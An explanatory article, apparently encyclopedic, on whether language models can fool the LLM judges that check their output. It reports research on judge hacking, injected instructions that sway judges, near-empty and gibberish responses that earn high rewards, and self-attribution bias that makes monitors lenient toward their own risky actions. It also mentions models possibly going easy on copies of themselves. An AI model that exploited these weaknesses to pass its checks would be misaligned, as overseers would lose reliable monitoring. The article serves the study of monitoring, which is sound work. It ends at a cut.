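# Whether a language model can fool the LLM judges that check its output

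## How a model comes to check its own output

A large language model (LLM) writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. The text may be an answer to a question, a computer program or a command to other software. Some of it is wrong or harmful, and there is too much of it for people to read. Developers therefore often have a language model check the output, and they release, execute or reward only what that model accepts. Researchers call the checking model a judge or, depending on the field, a verifier, monitor, critic or auditor. The model that wrote the output is the generator.

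In a self-audit, the judge is the generator itself, a copy of it, or a model built into the same system. Self-audits are appealing largely because they need no human labels and no second supplier, but a model that makes a mistake may also overlook it. Most measurements of how often this happens come from mathematics and programming, where a known answer or a test program can show whether the output was right. Few such checks exist for safety, so an error rate from grade-school arithmetic is weak evidence of how often a judge passes dangerous text, even if self-audits fail in similar ways in both areas.

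### From request to verdict

The simplest self-audit takes two calls to a model. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) tested a version in which the generator first responds to a user's request as usual. The system then copies the response into a fixed template with a question about whether the text is harmful, and sends it to a second instance, which may be the same model. This second instance receives the response without the conversation that led to it. The system blocks the response if the second instance judges it harmful, and otherwise delivers it to the user.

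A system can also try again after its output is rejected. In *Think Twice, Generate Once*, Phan, Li and Lei (2025) interrupt the generator every 32 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At each stop, the system appends an unfinished sentence about the text so far and compares the model's probabilities of continuing it with "harmless" and with "harmful". If "harmless" is at least as likely, generation continues. Otherwise, the system discards everything after the last checkpoint that passed and generates again from there, or gives a safe fallback answer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, this cut the success rate of adversarial requests from 77.5% to 5.9%. Unlike blocking the output, retrying gives the judge a new chance to err on each attempt.

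In both systems the judge works without a correct answer to compare against, which makes it a reference-free judge.

### Gate, filter and reward

The effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the system uses it. A gate uses the verdict to decide whether a single output goes ahead, so each error lets through one bad output or holds up one good one. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands with little supervision, use a gate when the model reviews its own changes before they enter a project. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) study this practice in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

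A filter works over several attempts at the same task. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, let a generator try a problem until the judge accepted an answer, up to ten times, and kept the last attempt if the judge accepted none. A common variant is best-of-N: the system draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a share *a* of the generator's answers is correct, and the judge accepts a share *t* of the correct answers and a share *m* of the wrong ones. With unlimited attempts, the share of accepted answers that are correct approaches

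*at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*m*).

This quantity is the judge's precision, and Lu and colleagues call its excess over *a* the verifier gain. If *t* equals *m*, the gain is zero no matter how many attempts the system makes. The formula treats all problems alike, although they differ. It still predicted the measured improvement well in experiments on 144 pairings of generator and judge, and its predictions were better at ten attempts than at three.

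When the verdict serves as a reward, training adjusts the generator's weights so that outputs like the accepted ones become more probable. *AudioRSI* (2026), a method for models that reason about sound recordings, uses this approach. For each question, the model writes several chains of reasoning, and a copy of the model compares them in pairs. The method multiplies the average result of each chain's comparisons by a constant and adds it to a reward for the outcome. The outcome reward keeps accuracy as a training goal, and the comparisons distinguish between chains that earn the same outcome reward.

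Accepting a bad output does more harm in training than at a gate, because it makes similar outputs more likely. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives this as the reason accepted wrong answers are the most worrying errors in training. They were also the more common error in its experiments, making up at least 70% of judges' mistakes in 14 of 20 conditions. A single system can combine these uses. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes judges that score outputs for training, judges that choose among solution paths, and judges whose written comments go back to the generator for a revision.

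### Early systems

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, already combined self-critique and reward. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In the same conversation, they asked it to criticise its answer according to a written principle and then rewrite it. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times per prompt, drawing at random from 16 principles, and trained a model on the rewritten answers. In a further stage, a separate model chose the less harmful of two responses. The researchers trained a preference model on many thousands of these choices and used its score as the reward.

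Crowdworkers rated the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm. With too much training, though, it became overly harsh or padded its answers with stock reassurance. Bai and colleagues called this Goodharting, after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Phute and colleagues followed with their gate in 2023. They collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and each model caught 98% of its own harmful responses. That is one miss in 50, and a sample that small can't distinguish a 2% error rate from one several times as high. For Llama 2, the researchers also hand-picked explicitly harmful responses, which are presumably easier to catch.

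In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues trained a model on its own scores of its responses. The model, a version of Llama 2, wrote four responses to each prompt and scored each from 0 to 5. The best and worst responses formed a pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Two rounds of this raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%. The average response also became more than twice as long, and the LLM judge that determined the win rate may have favoured longer responses. The researchers also compared responses to 50 prompts blind, and their ratings showed improvement too. Yuan and colleagues left open whether this training could reward responses that only looked good to the judge.

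*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) checks the request rather than the answer. Two instances of a model start at the same time. One writes an answer, which the system holds back, while the other examines the request for harmful intent. If it finds none, the system releases the answer with almost no delay. With GPT-4 in both roles, the average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak (attempts to get round a model's safety training) fell from about 32% to 5%. For most of these attacks, any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. GPT-4 was far stricter when examining requests than when answering them, but GPT-3.5, given the same instructions for examining, was laxer on nine of the ten attacks and no stricter on the tenth.

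### How closely judge and generator are related

Khullar and colleagues distinguish three of the ways a model can rate its own code, each separating the rating further from the writing. In the first, the model writes the code and rates it within one response. In the second, it rates the code in answer to a follow-up question in the same conversation, where the code appears as its own earlier turn. In the third, the code is presented in a fresh context as material from the user, and the judge has no record of having written it. They also distinguish on-policy tests, in which the model rates what it has just produced, from tests on a fixed collection of examples. This difference matters to anyone buying or building such a check because a judge can do well on the collection and worse on its own work.

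Lu and colleagues compared how models judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family (a developer's series of related models in different sizes), and those of models from other families. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems, mainly in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Verifier gains were largest when the judge came from a different family and smallest when a model checked its own solutions. However, they count a model before and after its later training as two families, so some "cross-family" pairs share most of their origins.

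A judge can also be related to a model through its training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured student models trained on text written by the judge itself or by a related model. The average bias was 23.6% when the judge had written the training text, 19.3% when the writer was a model descended from the judge and worked from the same instructions, 8.9% when writer and judge belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series. The paper measured favouritism between competing outputs, whereas Lu and colleagues measured errors in judging whether answers were right or wrong, but both found that a more distantly related judge is usually safer.

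### Counting a judge's errors

To count errors one needs a gold label, an independent measure of whether an output is good that stays hidden from both generator and judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used the known answers to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, answered them without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low on purpose, and then judged its own answers. Zhou's published rates correspond to these counts, rounded to whole answers:

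| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 266 | 10 | 276 |
| Wrong answers | 679 | 364 | 1,043 |
| Total | 945 | 374 | 1,319 |

The judge accepted 679 of 1,043 bad outputs, a miss rate of 65%, and rejected 10 of 276 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 4%. Its discrimination is the acceptance rate on good outputs minus the acceptance rate on bad ones, or 0.96 − 0.65 = 0.31. At zero, the verdict would carry no information about quality. If the model could retry until this judge accepted an output, accuracy would rise from 21% to about 28%, by the precision formula above.

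Discrimination is also called Youden's J. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it, or an equivalent rescaling, to choose judges, partly because the difference a judge measures between two generators is the real difference multiplied by J. If a new generator were correct ten percentage points more often and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge in the table would show an improvement of only three points.

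Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when bad outputs are rare. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while the second missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge was more accurate (90% to 85%), but the first scored higher on discrimination (0.61 to 0.49), which is the share of violations caught minus the share of acceptable responses flagged. A judge that accepted every response would catch no violations, yet its accuracy would be nearly 92%, higher than either judge's.

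Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often report the AUC of these scores, which is the probability that a random good output scores above a random bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one experiment by Khullar and colleagues, ratings of program patches had an AUC of 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh context and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same response. The AUC measures how well the scores rank outputs, but the miss rate also depends on the score at which the system starts accepting them.

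Papers differ in what they call a "false positive". Zhou uses the term for a wrong answer that the judge accepts (a miss), as do Lu and colleagues, whereas Phute and colleagues use it for a harmless response that the judge flags (a false alarm). Phute and colleagues report that Llama 2's false-positive rate fell from 42% to 9% when the question came after the text instead of before it. Llama 2 therefore flagged fewer harmless responses, but the share of harmful ones it caught hardly changed. This difference in terms doesn't affect discrimination, which is the same whichever class a paper calls positive.

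### How bad output gets through

The judge passed the 679 wrong answers in the table before any training against it. They are ordinary mistakes that the judge also made or failed to detect, and we can explain them without assuming a plan to fool the judge or pressure to please it.

Optimisation is a second way a model can come to fool its judge. Training and best-of-N sampling both select for outputs the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. This leads to judge hacking, where the acceptance rate rises without a matching rise in correctness as measured by the gold labels. When Zhou trained the model on its own verdicts, acceptance rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Judge hacking can happen without any intent to deceive, since it requires only many outputs and a rule for keeping some of them. A miss rate measured before optimisation can therefore be far below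 the rate afterwards.

A researcher testing the judge, or an attacker, may also instruct the generator to pass the check. Some researchers fear that capable models could start to undermine checks without instructions, for instance by going easy on other copies of themselves. Khullar and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the leniency in their experiments, but point out that the effect is similar, because the monitor rates a risky action more favourably when it recognises the action as its own. A lenient verdict alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause was a shared mistake, a side effect of training or an attempt to deceive.

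## Why a judge accepts bad output

The case for self-audits is that a model may answer a harmful request that it would have labelled harmful if asked to classify it. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving Llama-3.1-8B 50 harmful requests disguised with a published jailbreak template. The model identified 100% of the requests as harmful when asked to classify them, but resisted only 34% when asked to respond.

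The researchers repeated the comparison on five models with 500 requests and a different disguise:

| Model | Identified as harmful | Answered safely | Identified, but answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 53% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92% | 35% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 8% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 21% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 37% | 63% |

The last column shows the cases where the model could recognise the harm but answered anyway, which a self-audit might catch. For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, these made up more than half of the requests. However, all 500 requests were harmful, so the recognition rates don't account for false alarms, and a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. The researchers also used a GPT model to decide which answers were harmful, so their gold labels were an LLM judge's verdicts.

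Ding and colleagues examined the internal activations of three of the models. Openly harmful requests produced different activations from harmless ones, and disguising a harmful request moved its activations towards those of harmless requests. Adding an instruction to check for harm moved them back. The researchers also deleted words from the input to measure how much each affected the output. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, about a third of the words of the original harmful request were among the 15 most influential when the model was classifying, compared with a sixth when it was answering. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a disguise shifts the model's processing towards the surface task and that asking directly about harm shifts it back.

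Their remedy, SAGE, puts that question into the prompt. Before responding, the model has to look for harmful content and for harmful tasks nested inside innocent ones. SAGE cut the average success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak from 57% to 1% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 67% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 5% on Gemma-2-9B. Phute and colleagues' check of finished responses, which the researchers ran for comparison, cut the averages only to 7%, 29% and 25%, respectively.

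It also blocked harmless answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 75% to 59% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 69% to 50% for Gemma-2-9B, presumably because false alarms replaced correct answers with refusals. More than 80% of jailbreak attempts that posed the request as a programming task still succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A model's ability to recognise a harmful request is therefore weak evidence that it will recognise the harm in its own answer.

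### Plausible answers and the pass rate

A judge without a reference answer can rely only on what it learned in training to tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhou argues that such a judge scores how right an answer looks and will therefore accept wrong answers that look right.

Let *a* be the generator's true accuracy, *M* the judge's miss rate and *F* its false-alarm rate. A share *a* of the outputs is correct, and the judge accepts all of these except the fraction *F*. The remaining share, 1 − *a*, is wrong, and the judge accepts a fraction *M* of it. Adding the two gives the share of all outputs that the judge accepts:

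pass rate = *a*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*)*M*.

Subtracting the true accuracy *a* gives the amount by which the pass rate overstates it:

gap = (1 − *a*)*M* − *aF*.

Suppose a generator's accuracy *a* is 0.2, and its judge accepts a fraction *M* = 0.9 of wrong outputs and rejects a fraction *F* = 0.04 of correct ones. These values are close to what Zhou measured after training a generator on its own verdicts. Of 1,000 outputs, 200 are correct and the judge accepts 192 of them. It also accepts 720 of the 800 wrong ones. The pass rate is therefore 0.91, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy is 0.71. Someone who saw only the verdicts would think the generator was right about nine times out of ten.

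The gap between the share of outputs the judge accepts and the share that are correct, *a*, can't exceed 1 − *a*. Only wrong outputs that the judge accepts can widen the gap, and wrong outputs make up 1 − *a* of the total. Rejecting correct outputs can only narrow it. The gap reaches its maximum, 0.8 in this example, when the judge accepts everything.

The same judge therefore looks very different depending on whose work it checks. The next table keeps *M* at 0.9 and *F* at 0.04 and changes only the generator:

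| True accuracy | Pass rate | Gap | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 9% |

The pass rate hardly moves, although the last generator is more than four times as accurate as the first.

Zhou's measurements follow this pattern. When Qwen3-4B answered grade-school problems without written reasoning, the ceiling was 0.79 and the gap reached 0.74 after training. With written reasoning, the model was right 84% of the time before training, so the ceiling was 0.16, and the gap was 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap was slightly negative because the judge rejected more true answers than it accepted false ones.

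Zhou held accuracy down on purpose in the grade-school experiment, but a large gap also appeared when Qwen3-1.7B used its normal written reasoning to write programs and then judged them, with no training against the judge. About 30% of the programs passed hidden tests, the judge accepted 45% of those that failed, and the gap was 0.28. The formula implies that the judge's false-alarm rate was about 12%. The judge read the programs but did not run them, so it could accept a tidy program with a bug.

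Zhou calls the ceiling a falsifiable bound, which is only partly right. If *a* is the accuracy when the gap is measured, the bound can't fail, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. If *a* is the accuracy before training, the bound predicts the gap after training and can fail. That prediction depends on training not making the generator worse.

A small gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy doesn't prove that a judge is good either. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 90% of wrong ones. The pass rate equals the true accuracy, so the gap is zero, but the judge doesn't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones at all. This matters for safety, where most outputs are harmless. If 1% of a system's outputs are dangerous, the gap can't exceed one percentage point, even if the judge accepts every dangerous output. The miss rate,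 which is the share of bad outputs the judge accepts, is a more useful measure, but Zhou's miss rates come from mathematics and code.

A reference-free judge measures more than plausibility. Before any training, Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge had discrimination well above zero. Llama-3.1-8B, in the same role, accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, though this rate varies between models. Answers that look right are often right, and the risk is that the judge will also accept the ones that aren't.

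### The output is part of the judge's prompt

A judge can also go wrong because a language model reads its instructions, the task and the text under review as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the text under review begins and ends, but instructions or apparent verdicts inside it may still influence the verdict of a model trained to follow instructions, regardless of the text's quality.

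Research on this weakness is recent. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) screened 863 works, reviewed 45 in detail, and found that earlier surveys of LLM judges mentioned attacks only briefly, if at all.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe one of the broadest tests, RobustJudge, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. It covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 models. A small model wrote deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation, summarising and mathematics, and people confirmed the answers were bad. The attacker could change the answer but not the judge's instructions. The judge either scored the answer from 1 to 10 or chose between it and a good reference answer, seeing the pair in both orders.

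On translation, the strongest attack succeeded 95% of the time when the judge scored answers and 51% of the time when it chose between them. The 95% figure is less serious than it sounds, because any rise in the score counted as a success, after a correction for changes in the quality of the text. An answer that went from 2 to 3 counted, although few systems would accept a 3. The 51% figure is more serious, because a judge choosing at random would prefer the poor answer 50% of the time.

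In RobustJudge, judges under attack failed to prefer the reference answer in 62% to 74% of comparisons when the task was to summarise text, summarise code or write code, and in 28% to 31% when it involved logic, mathematics or factual knowledge. These rates are averages over three attacks and four judges. Li and colleagues suggest that summaries call for partly subjective judgements, which make it hard to tell manipulation from quality. Deciding whether a text is dangerous often calls for such judgements too. RobustJudge did not test safety verdicts, but results from mathematics may well understate how easily text can sway a judge's decision about safety.

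The wording of the judge's instructions made an even larger difference. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, three attacks on translation succeeded 1% of the time on average under one widely used template, 13% under another and 43% under a third. No template was best for every judge. Mistral-7B failed in 62% of comparisons, the worst average in the test, under the same template that held the attacks to 1% with Llama-3.1-8B.

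Li and colleagues then searched for a better prompt template, using one judge (OpenChat-3.5), one attack and one pair of languages. The template they found helped Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B considerably. But when they tested OpenChat-3.5 on other language pairs and attacks, it failed 6% of the time with the new template, compared with 2% with the best existing one. A developer who edits a judge's prompt should therefore repeat the robustness tests.

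Using a stronger model as the judge is not a safe substitute for such tests. In a comparison of ten judges, attacks raised scores about 76% of the time, both for models specially trained to judge and for general-purpose models. The rate was 92% for gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and 83% for GPT-5, although GPT-5's scores moved by only about 1.2 points out of 10 on average.

Defences reduced the problem at a cost. Without any defence, attacks on translation succeeded about 60% of the time:

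- Breaking the text into unusual tokens before judging cut this to 17%, but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal scoring of honest answers.
- Asking another LLM to screen the text for manipulation cut it to 27%, but the screen let through only 67% of honest answers.
- Marking the boundaries of the text more clearly, or repeating the judge's instructions after it, kept over 90% of normal scoring but left the success rate above 60%.

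The attacks in these tests did not adapt to the defences. Li and colleagues expect an attacker who knew the defence to be more of a threat.

Using the same model as both generator and judge adds another risk, since text that sways the generator may also sway the judge. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025) reports bypassing both a generator and a guardrail built on the same kind of model. A prompt can also instruct a model to mislead its examiners. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) found that models with deceptive system prompts led audits of their hidden behaviour to confident but wrong conclusions.

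The style of an output can change a judge's verdict even when no one is trying to fool the judge. *Know Thy Judge*, a study of commonly used safety judges, found that changing only the style of a model's output raised the share of harmful outputs the judges missed by up to 24 percentage points. This is one reason to hide the generator's explanations from the judge, as some coding systems do.

### Judges that can see the correct answer

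Judges can accept bad output even when they are given the correct answer to compare it with. The comparison should spare them from guessing what is right and help them reject answers that merely look good, but *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that many judges with the correct answer accepted responses that contained no answer at all.

The researchers found the problem when a training run collapsed. They were rewarding a generator whenever a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, decided that its response matched the reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens with no reasoning, but the judge kept accepting them. The researchers then collected ten of these near-empty responses and submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning, so that any acceptance was a judging error.

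The table gives the average miss rate and the worst one, which is the highest for any single response on any one test set. The last column gives Cohen's kappa for each judge's agreement with human verdicts on 500 ordinary responses, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Average miss rate | Worst miss rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 81% | 95% | 0.81 |
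| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 31% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

A developer who compared these judges with people on ordinary responses would have seen little sign of these failures. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but its average miss rate was more than four times as high. Claude 4 Sonnet's miss rate averaged 12% but was 58% on one combination of response and test set. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 6% and 37%.

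To address this problem, the researchers trained a new judge, Master-RM-7B. They started with 160,000 ordinary examples, each with a question, reference answer, response and verdict. For 20,000 of the questions, they had another model write a worked solution, kept only its first sentence, which usually just restates the task, and labelled that sentence an incorrect response. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples. None of the ten test responses was in the training data, so the near-zero miss rate shows that the training also worked on similar responses the judge had not seen. The training did not reduce the judge's agreement with people.

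The added examples account for only part of the improvement, though. Multi-sub RM, the same base model trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone, had already cut the average miss rate from 13% to 1.1%. The added examples helped most with the worst case, where the miss rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They also teach the judge to reject only one kind of bad response. Zhao and colleagues did not train it to reject complete, convincing solutions that contain an arithmetic error.

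Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average miss rate from 67% to 51%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models of 7 to 14 billion parameters balanced accuracy and robustness better than the largest ones. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had the lowest miss rate, but its agreement with people was only 0.10.

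Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's miss rate on grade-school mathematics from 88% to zero. Without the question, the judge can do little except compare the response with the reference answer, which is its task. The benefit was less reliable in general reasoning, where the judge often needs the question to understand the answer. On one of the two general-reasoning test sets, the miss rate fell only from 62% to 50%.

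### High scores for gibberish

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) went beyond near-empty responses and tested whether a judge would favour text that any reader would recognise as meaningless. They studied reward models, which developers use to train other models and which return a single number instead of a written verdict. Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models.

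The researchers trained a model to produce text that this reward model scored highly, using only its scores as feedback. They then compared the trained model's responses with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts. In two versions of the experiment, 97.6% and 100% of the gibberish responses scored higher than GPT-5's answer. GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5 points, while the gibberish averaged 33.6 in one version and 43.8 in the other.

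Random sequences of tokens averaged −3.4 and never beat GPT-5, so the reward model handled ordinary nonsense correctly and was not simply returning arbitrary numbers for unfamiliar input. Only an optimisation process found the nonsense that it rated highly. A test with random or hand-written bad examples would have missed the flaw.

The result is weaker evidence of how often normal training goes wrong in this way, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately steered the search away from natural language and switched off the usual penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. With that penalty, a generator that begins by writing normal sentences is less likely to end up writing gibberish. It could still find readable text that the reward model overrates, which would be harder for people to notice.

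### Safety judges against human labels

Most of the evidence so far concerns tasks with known answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety judges against human labels. The researchers gave four open models 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, using five methods that ranged from simply asking to automated jailbreaks. People rated 6,642 of the outputs on a five-point scale from plain refusal to full compliance, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful.

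Four widely used safety judges classified a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Their average accuracy was in the fifties, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the score at which a judge flags an output would not have helped much. For JailJudge, one of the four, the AUC on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack method, so its scores barely ranked harmful outputs above harmless ones.

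The way the researchers chose the outputs explains part of this. Labelling everything would have been too expensive, because most attempts fail and end in an obvious refusal, so they ran another judge first and sent human raters only the outputs it flagged as harmful. This removed the easy cases, which account for most of a safety judge's accuracy, and kept the harmless outputs that the first judge had wrongly flagged. The coin flip in the title describes performance on these difficult cases, and the same judges would do better on everything a model writes. The raters never saw the harmful outputs that the first judge missed, so the study couldn't measure how common they were.

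If the paper's counts are right, nearly four in five of the first judge's alarms were false. The paper reports that human raters classed 1,437 of the outputs as harmful and 5,205 as not harmful. Its text swaps the percentages for the two classes, but the counts fit its description of the ratings, which grow rarer as harmfulness increases.

False alarms like these inflate the measured success rate of jailbreaks, because each harmless output that a judge flags counts as a successful attack. The inflation is greatest for methods that make many attempts at each request, since every attempt is another chance of a false alarm. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling looked like the most successful attack, but it was the least successful once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

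The judges also tended to be wrong about the same outputs. On outputs that the other three judges had all misclassified, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, another's from 59% to 30% and a third's from 51% to 23%. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. For some kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human raters.

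## How a model judges its own work

The weaknesses described so far can affect any LLM judge, whoever wrote the output. A self-audit adds another, because a model may rate its own output more favourably than other text. Self-preference and self-attribution bias have similar names but are different effects. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output when choosing among alternatives, which may be justified if that output really is the best. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appears to be the judge's own. The higher rating is unjustified because only the presentation has changed.

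### Choosing its own answer

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This was the largest gap among the eight models, and three of the others were slightly biased against their own responses.

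On tasks with known answers, researchers can check whether a judge prefers its own answers because they are better or because it is biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but largely because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge picks its own wrong answer, persisted mainly when the judge was bad at the task.

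Some of that harmful preference is only uncertainty. Suppose a judge's answers are better than a rival's on 30% of questions, but the judge chooses between them by tossing a coin. It votes for itself 50% of the time, which is 20 points too often, although it has no preference at all. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this using questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than its rival's. The researchers had the judge compare the rival's answer first with its own and then with an equally bad answer from another model, and counted only the difference between the two votes as bias.

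Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning, but it gave other models' wrong answers a higher chance. Some bias remained on open-ended requests. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this bias grew with model size, from about zero in the smallest models to 12 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter model.

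A judge that errs because it is uncertain will make similar errors on other models' answers, so hiding which model wrote an answer won't help. Longer reasoning might help, but the evidence is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found only limited support for that effect after their correction.

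### Rating its own actions

Khullar and colleagues had judges rate the same action in different positions, which avoided the question of whether a model's preference for its own work was deserved. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all released in 2024 or 2025. In the coding tasks, models wrote patches for real software issues and then rated how correct or how risky the patches were. For the risk ratings, the researchers hid instructions in the project's code that led models to write insecure patches, and kept only the patches that followed those instructions. In the computer-use tasks, models rated actions such as responding to a phishing email or forwarding confidential documents.

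The AUCs given earlier, 0.99 in a fresh context and 0.89 in the same response, are for GPT-5 rating its own patches. Its AUC was 0.92 when it was asked for the rating in a follow-up question. The project's own tests determined which patches counted as correct. Ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones. The developer could have corrected for an equal rise by raising the acceptance threshold.

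In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the hidden instructions when the patch was presented as the judge's own work. Every patch in that set was insecure, so the judge's miss rate rose fivefold.

In a simulation with email tools, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in which it rated its own action as riskier were five to ten times less common.

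The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. It did weaken the bias in some cases, perhaps because the text under review then looked less like something the model had just produced.

### Why labels and fixed tests mislead

The bias depends more on whether the output appears in the judge's own earlier turn than on what the judge is told about who wrote it. In a fresh context, Khullar and colleagues told the judge that it had written a patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention the author. A given judge's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings changed much more when the patch was presented in the model's own earlier turn. Deleting the words "you wrote this" but keeping the check in the same conversation therefore leaves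 the main source of the bias in place.

Labels may matter more where there is no right answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models rated sets of story ideas. Each set contained 20 sentences that a model had picked from the same pool of 200, so the judges could not tell from the wording which model had picked them. A set scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model", regardless of which model had picked it. All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own.

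These results conflict less than they seem to. A difference of 0.43 on a seven-point scale is equivalent to only slightly more than half a point on a ten-point scale. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by 0.2 on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered the rating for feasibility. Leaving labels out is still a sensible precaution for safety verdicts, which are often partly subjective.

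Self-attribution bias also helps explain why a judge can do well on fixed examples and worse on its own work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the two self-attributing formats, its AUC stayed at 0.99, so this kind of test would not have revealed a problem with either format. When GPT-5 rated the same patches, which it had written, its AUC fell in both formats. The two cases differ in which model was judging as well as in whether the judge wrote the patches, but Khullar and colleagues found the same pattern across many pairs of models, with the inflation concentrated where the judge had written the patch itself.

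Suppose a developer accepts patches that score at least 7 out of 10, because only 2% of the bad patches in a fixed collection score that high. If the model gives its own bad patches two extra points, every bad patch that would have scored 5 or 6 also passes. The share of bad patches accepted in use could then be many times 2%. A realistic test has the model produce the outputs itself and rate them in the format the finished system will use.

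The bias also appeared with fixed actions in some of the computer-use tasks, so fixed examples don't always hide it. The experiments used short, simple interactions, so the size of the effect in a many-turn agent session is uncertain.

### Recognition, familiarity and commitment

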